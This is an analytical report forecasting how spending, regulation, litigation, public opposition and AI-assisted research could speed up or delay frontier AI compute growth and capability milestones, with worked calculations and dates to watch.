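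Texas is a much more important location. In August Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres that need at least 75 megawatts. Nearly 200 large users of electricity, many of them data centres, had applied to connect in the first quarter of 2026, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Companies could avoid the pause by building their own power plants, but Abbott largely blocked this in September by stopping environmental permits too, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The grid operator expects to finish the audit behind the pause in December, but National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed end date.

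A short pause would have little effect, but a long one would matter because developers have requested far more power in Texas than the whole state uses at its peak, and other states would struggle to host even the serious projects behind those requests.

### What opposition costs in time

Heatmap's $260 billion would have been spent over several years. Spread evenly over four years, it comes to $65 billion a year, or 8% of the roughly $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026. In the comparison between American and Chinese labs, a doubling of compute was worth a little over three months of progress. If none of the spending moves elsewhere and labs end up with 8% less compute, they would be set back by about 12 days. If a doubling is worth ten and a half months, as it is when only compute counts, the delay is about five and a half weeks.

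Another $1 trillion of projects face serious opposition, and about half of the contested projects this year were cancelled. By the same method, losing $500 billion over four years would cause a delay of 3.5 weeks to 2.5 months.

These estimates are probably too high for now. In May the rating agency Moody's considered chip shortages a more pressing limit than local opposition, and a company that lacks chips can wait for a site. The estimates could be too low by 2028 if power becomes the main constraint, because approved sites would then be harder to replace.

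Companies may be able to buy some local support for data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it raised their energy bill by $5 a month. Paying every American household $5 a month would cost about $8 billion a year, or 1% of the technology companies' spending. Lowering neighbours' bills would cost much less than losing a site, though it wouldn't address complaints about noise and water use.

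### Copyright and liability

Copyright affects training data. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Damages could have been much higher than the settlement, up to around $75 billion, which is more than a year of Anthropic's current revenue. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work copied wilfully, and the settlement covered about half a million books. Labs therefore face a small chance of an enormous award, which gives them a good reason to settle.

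The courts haven't settled whether training itself is legal. Two California judges found fair use in 2025, though one thought such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Labs can reduce the legal risk by buying books, licensing archives and using synthetic data. Large labs can afford these options more easily than small ones can.

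Liability for accidents affects research more directly. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A penalty of $1 billion would equal about nine days of OpenAI's revenue. A court order restricting how OpenAI runs its agents could hurt the company more, because it uses many agents in testing and research.

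In principle, liability makes a lab pay for harm to others, which the racing labs in Gan's model largely ignore. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit works better for preventing a costly break-in than for preventing a catastrophe.

### Binding rules

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the government can regulate it, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle AI better. A politician therefore can't count on winning many votes by promising to regulate AI.

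No federal law limits how fast American labs may develop models, and the White House accord is voluntary. The main binding rules are these:

| Law | What a lab must do | Cost of breaking it | Room to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release later in Europe, or not at all |
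| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Little, but compliance is cheap |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment before offering many public services | Fines or suspension of the service | Research and internal use are exempt |

Ignoring the European law could bring a 3% fine, which would cost Anthropic about $2 billion at its current revenue. Complying costs much less. Hiring 50 people at $1 million each would take less than 0.1% of that revenue. The rules could slow a release by weeks or months, and companies have sometimes kept products out of Europe. In 2024, for example, Meta said it wouldn't release its multimodal Llama models there because of regulatory uncertainty.

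Most of these duties have little effect on research, because they apply mainly when a company offers a model to the public. California's law also requires reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't let the state stop a training run. China's rules could become stricter. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that the country's planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

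Public pressure can also work without a law, by making companies fear the consequences of an accident. Pointer reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only a month after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

### Could AI go the way of nuclear power?

A Gallup survey cited by Fortune found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. Opposition helped stop the growth of American nuclear power. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors after ordering them. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished at a cost of about $6 billion but abandoned before it went into commercial operation, largely because the county refused to take part in evacuation planning.

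Economic conditions contributed to the cancellations along with public pressure, and many of the cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made every delay expensive. Interest also makes delays expensive for data centres. At the 7.75% rate on the Lake Mariner debt, a one-year delay to a $10 billion project costs $775 million in interest if the developer has already borrowed the full amount.

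But a utility that cancelled a reactor could burn coal instead and sell customers the same electricity. An AI lab has no such substitute for compute, and its customers want more than it can supply. A reactor also has to be fairly close to the people who use its power, whereas a model trained in one state can serve customers worldwide.

American nuclear output kept growing after construction stopped because operators learned to keep existing reactors running for more of the year. Nuclear power still provided about a fifth of the country's electricity decades later. AI labs could gain much more from existing chips by finding better methods, so even a complete halt to construction would slow capability growth without ending it.

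The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI may be that every American reactor needs a federal licence, which can be refused, while a lab needs no licence to train a model. A serious accident could persuade Congress to require one. Labs would then have to leave the country to avoid a refusal, and their data centres would be hard to move.

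## Combining the incentives into a forecast

Customers, investors, rivals and governments mostly affect capability through the same few inputs, so a forecast can combine their effects by changing those inputs. The example below estimates when frontier labs will have 100 times as much compute as they have now. Its numbers are illustrative, though each is close to a published figure.

| Input | Growth per year | Closest published figure |
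|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.6 times | TrendForce's forecast for nine cloud companies in 2027 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 times | Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips |
| Frontier labs' share of compute | 1.3 times | Growth of OpenAI's share in 2025 |

By the growth identity, the labs' compute grows by a factor of 1.6 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.7 a year. A hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln 2.7 = 4.6 years. If the labs' share stays constant, the growth factor falls to 2.08 a year, and the same increase takes 6.3 years.

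The faster figure can't hold for the frontier labs as a group, because their share would pass 100% in about three years. In a more realistic version, the share starts at 45%, grows to 76% over two years, and then stays there. In that case, the hundredfold increase takes 5.6 years.

Compute per dollar is also uncertain for labs that rent. Bhagat reports in *NVIDIA's AI Cloud Revenues Nearly Triple* that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip has risen by more than 60% since its introduction. If higher prices fully offset the gains from better chips, compute would grow only as fast as spending, and the hundredfold increase would take almost ten years at a constant share.

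### How wrong spending forecasts have been

Wall Street analysts have badly underestimated spending on AI. A Barron's analysis carried by Mint (2026) found that analysts' estimates of fiscal 2027 capital expenditure had risen by an average of 183% across five companies, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade.

| Company | Rise in the estimate for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
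| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

After a 183% rise, the latest estimate is 2.8 times the original. If compute grows 2.08-fold a year, an error of that size moves every milestone by about 17 months. The analysts were also wrong in the same direction about all five companies, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't have helped much.

Adding another 183% to today's estimates would be a mistake, though, because it would raise the 2027 forecast from over $1 trillion to almost $3 trillion, and factories and power companies couldn't deliver that much in a year. The companies' own plans have also stopped rising. Fitzgerald adds up the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October.

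It is better to try several growth rates. Analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend about $800 billion in 2026. For 2027, Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Nvidia's Colette Kress expects about $1.3 trillion that year from the five largest companies, according to the German report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). The table holds each growth rate constant and assumes the labs' share does not grow.

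| Spending growth per year | Basis | Years to 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | $1 trillion in 2027 | 9.5 |
| 1.45 times | Bank of America's upper figure | 7.3 |
| 1.6 times | Kress and TrendForce | 6.3 |
| 2.06 times | A repeat of 2026, by TrendForce's figures | 4.7 |

The table takes growth rates measured over one or two years and extends them over five to ten. At growth of 1.6 times a year, $1.5 trillion in 2027 would become over $6 trillion in 2030. Unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy by then, even the 6.3-year figure extends the trend too far.

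### Removing one buyer

Losing a single buyer is a level shift. If spending falls by a fraction x for good, every later milestone slips by

delay = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln(yearly growth)

The Pentagon's request for AI supercomputers equals about 2% of the cloud companies' forecast spending for 2027, and adding its whole drone request brings the figure to 5.6%. If growth is 2.7 times a year, losing 2% of the spending delays it by about one week, and losing 5.6% delays it by about three weeks. At 2.08 times a year, the delays are ten days and four weeks. If the money is lost for only one year, the delay is shorter and shrinks as later purchases outweigh the missing chips.

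This method underestimates the influence of anyone who can change more than their own spending. A government can also pass laws, approve power plants or block exports, and a chip manufacturer can decide how many factories to build. If such a decision slows the growth of everyone's spending from 1.6 to 1.5 times a year, the hundredfold increase takes seven months longer, even if the government or manufacturer spends nothing.

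Beliefs can affect the pace of AI as much as laws can. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that the stock market fell so far in November that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia. Even METR's small study of Anthropic changed several prominent forecasts by years. If such a study leads investors to fund more chips, or politicians to restrict them, it could affect the pace of AI far more than its cost suggests.

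### Requests, promises and double counting

The 2% and 5.6% figures also reflect requests that Congress hasn't approved. If the supercomputers have a one-in-ten chance of being funded, a forecaster should count their one-week effect as a tenth of a week.

A forecast for 2027 should include only what companies will pay for and receive that year, not everything they have committed to buy. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services and has another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that haven't started, 王 reports. The total is about five times its capital expenditure for 2026. Cloud companies' order backlog reached $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier, according to Bhagat. The forecast also shouldn't add commitments to backlogs, because a lab's promise to rent chips is also counted in the cloud company's backlog.

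Suppliers' investments are especially easy to count more than once. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and AMD were among the companies that bought Anthropic shares privately when the company went public, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a lab, the lab pays that money to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends it on chips, announcements of the three deals add up to $3 billion, but the lab gets the use of at most $1 billion of chips.

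Forecasters can also double-count investment by including the same money under both commercial and strategic spending. If a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre for business customers, and a president calls it a victory over China, the total is still $10 billion. If the president's support got the project its permits six months early, the government's contribution is the six months saved.

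### From compute to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn compute into dates for METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts:

1. The horizon depends on effective training compute (raw compute times the efficiency of the methods). With the methods held fixed, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.
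2. Better methods come from experiments, which need compute too. New ideas get harder to find, so methods keep improving at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing. By an estimate for OpenAI that they cite, ten times the compute for experiments eventually makes methods about nine times as efficient.

If both kinds of compute grow tenfold, effective compute grows about 90-fold and the horizon becomes almost eight times as long.

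The model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Using logarithmic growth rates,

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so the ratio of the two growth rates is close to 1. If compute grew 2.08-fold a year, the horizon would double every 11 months instead of every seven. Going from a model that can do 20-hour tasks to one that can do 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work, would take 6.3 years.

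Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family the methods are nearly the same, so differences between models come mostly from compute. Multiplying compute by a given amount lengthened the horizon by a similar factor in both families, across about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

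They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The 80% milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

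*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already shown how sensitive such dates are to the growth rate. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. A one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1's release, in autumn 2029, if the horizon doubled every 218 days, but in August 2027 if it doubled every four months. Doubling o1's starting horizon would move the 2029 date forward by only 218 days.

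If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, a slowdown in compute causes longer delays. Even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding researchers to the model makes less difference, since halving the growth of compute still lowers the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

Recent progress has been faster than the model's past trend. Since mid-2024 the horizon has grown about eightfold a year by Wiblin's figure, while OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is therefore 1.5 on a logarithmic scale. If this ratio lasts and compute grows 2.08-fold a year, the horizon will grow threefold a year and become a hundred times longer in 4.2 years. New training methods may have raised the ratio temporarily. AI that does research may also have raised it, a possibility Whitfill and colleagues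 leave out.

### If AI speeds up its own research

Compute limits progress in their model, so better AI researchers can't start a rapid loop of self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes this assumption harder to defend. METR estimates that progress has sped up 1.9-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The next table applies that number to the whole frontier, which is generous because METR studied only one company. The milestone is the amount of progress that would take 6.3 years without help from AI.

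| Effect of AI on the pace of progress | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| 1.7 times for two years, then none | 4.9 |
| 1.7 times throughout | 3.7 |
| 1.7 times at first, rising 25% with each former year's worth of progress | 2.0 |

In the last row, AI progresses almost seven times as fast as before by the time it reaches the milestone. The 25% is an invented figure representing a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The loop could weaken if easy ideas run out or experiments have to wait for chips.

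A forecaster who extends a recent benchmark trend and then multiplies by 1.7 counts some of this effect twice, because the recent trend already includes some of AI's help. Applying the multiplier to an older trend avoids this.

### If investors withdraw

Some investors are already uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in the first trading session after its October results, according to LaC News24. Under Bank of America's forecast, the hyperscalers' own cash flow would fall about $163 billion short of their 2027 investments. But *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first day of trading went well even as US indexes hit seven-month lows, so investors haven't turned against AI labs in general.

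This table assumes that spending will grow 1.6-fold a year for two more years before anything changes, because of existing orders. It also assumes that the labs' share stays constant and that no chips wear out.

| Spending after two years | Years to 10 times the compute | Years to 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.6-fold a year | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Flat for two years, then 1.6-fold again | 3.7 | 7.4 |
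| Flat permanently | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 4.9 | 13.5 |

Even a severe withdrawal of investment delays the tenfold increase by less than two years, but it can delay the hundredfold increase by as much as seven years. A two-year freeze ultimately causes a delay of only about a year, so whether investors return matters more than the initial fall.

Labs could do somewhat better than the table suggests, because chips would become cheaper in a slump and labs with cash could take over compute from companies that gave up. Mint reports that the financial historian John Turner calls such episodes "useful bubbles", because railway and dot-com investors paid for infrastructure that benefited society even when they lost money. But AI chips go out of date much sooner than railways, so labs would have less time to benefit.

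Demand still looks strong. Mint reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. A withdrawal would therefore probably require revenue far below expectations, a financial crisis or an accident that led to a change in the law.

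### Superhuman researchers in 2027, or full automation in 2040

The AI Futures Project has published the best-known forecast of short timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, meaning AI so good that a lab would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

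They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast today | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

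The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over a short period. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps, or its benchmark scores exaggerate its progress, several of the methods will be wrong at the same time. But the last three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress.

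The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed their dates only slightly and began using labs' revenue as one way to predict coding automation. METR's report then implied a speed-up that even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

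Its scenario *AI 2027* also has a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. But AI's contribution to research, which is a different measure, is now five months ahead of the scenario by their reading of METR's results.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, still much sooner than in an earlier interview with Patel, when he and Tamay Besiroglu expected it to take three decades.

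Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps finding ways to use the same chips more efficiently, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario. If he is right, chips will continue to limit progress, and the people who pay for them will keep much of their influence over its pace. If Kokotajlo is right, a lab might soon need much less new money to keep accelerating.

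Thompson notes in *The five most important debates in AI right now* that Claude's ability to suggest a better research direction than a person who had made a mistake roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. But an international team found in July that AI agents couldn't tell when they had solved a problem adequately, and newer models gave similar results in September.

Other forecasters fall between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

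### Weighing the cases

Combining the cases requires a probability for each one. The weights below are invented, except in the first row, where one column uses Erdil's 20% and the other uses 55% for Kokotajlo's "above 50%". Their predictions are about a different milestone, so the table only illustrates how much the disagreement matters.

| Case | Years to the milestone | Weight with Erdil's view | Weight with Kokotajlo's view |
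|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research more and more | 2.0 | 20% | 55% |
| AI keeps progress 1.7 times as fast | 3.7 | 35% | 20% |
| The speed-up ends after two years | 4.9 | 20% | 11% |
| No speed-up from AI | 6.3 | 15% | 8% |
| Spending stops growing, and AI gives no speed-up | 11.1 | 10% | 6% |

The median time to the milestone is 3.7 years under Erdil's view, with a 20% chance of reaching it within three years. Under Kokotajlo's view, the median is 2.0 years and the chance is 55%.

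The median can exaggerate how much a forecaster's view has changed. If the first case rises from 45% to 55% and the others shrink in proportion, the median falls by 20 months but the average falls by only four. This may partly explain why Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher jumped from about 2030 to 2027 after one report. Probabilities for several dates are more informative than a single median.

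### Dates to watch

Some of the evidence that could settle these questions is expected by known dates. Anthropic said on 5 November that it would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Oracle expects its capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall, according to 王. Goldman Sachs expects 2030 to be Anthropic's first full year of positive free cash flow, according to Mint.

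| Date | What to check | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Anthropic's analysis of its own pace | Give the AI speed-up cases more weight if it adds evidence that outsiders can check, and less if it finds that AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration |
| Late January 2027, if companies keep to last year's schedule | 2027 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Keep spending growth at 1.6 if they total about $1.2 trillion, and cut it to 1.25 if they total about $900 billion |
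| End of September 2027 | Whether any lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone | If not, move weight from the first case to the second, because two of the four methods will have failed |
| End of 2027 | Erdil's predictions about games and laundry | If AI can do both but still needs human researchers, move towards Erdil's weights. If it can do neither, expect slower progress outside coding |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's AI researcher | A clear miss moves weight towards the cases in which the speed-up ends or never grows |
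| Mid-2028 | Cloud spending as Oracle's fiscal 2029 begins | Ignore a fall at Oracle alone, since Oracle has already announced it. If Amazon and Microsoft cut too, set spending growth to 1 |
| End of 2028 | Frontier labs' share of the world's compute | Leave out share growth if it has levelled off |
| 2030 | Anthropic's free cash flow | If it is still negative, give an investor withdrawal more weight |

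A deliberate slowdown could make most of these dates later. When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, according to *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026). That promise alone shouldn't change the forecast. A pause at one lab while its rivals continue should add no more than a month or two. If all the leading labs stopped training and research for six months, the delay should be at most six months, and probably less because new chips would keep arriving during the pause.
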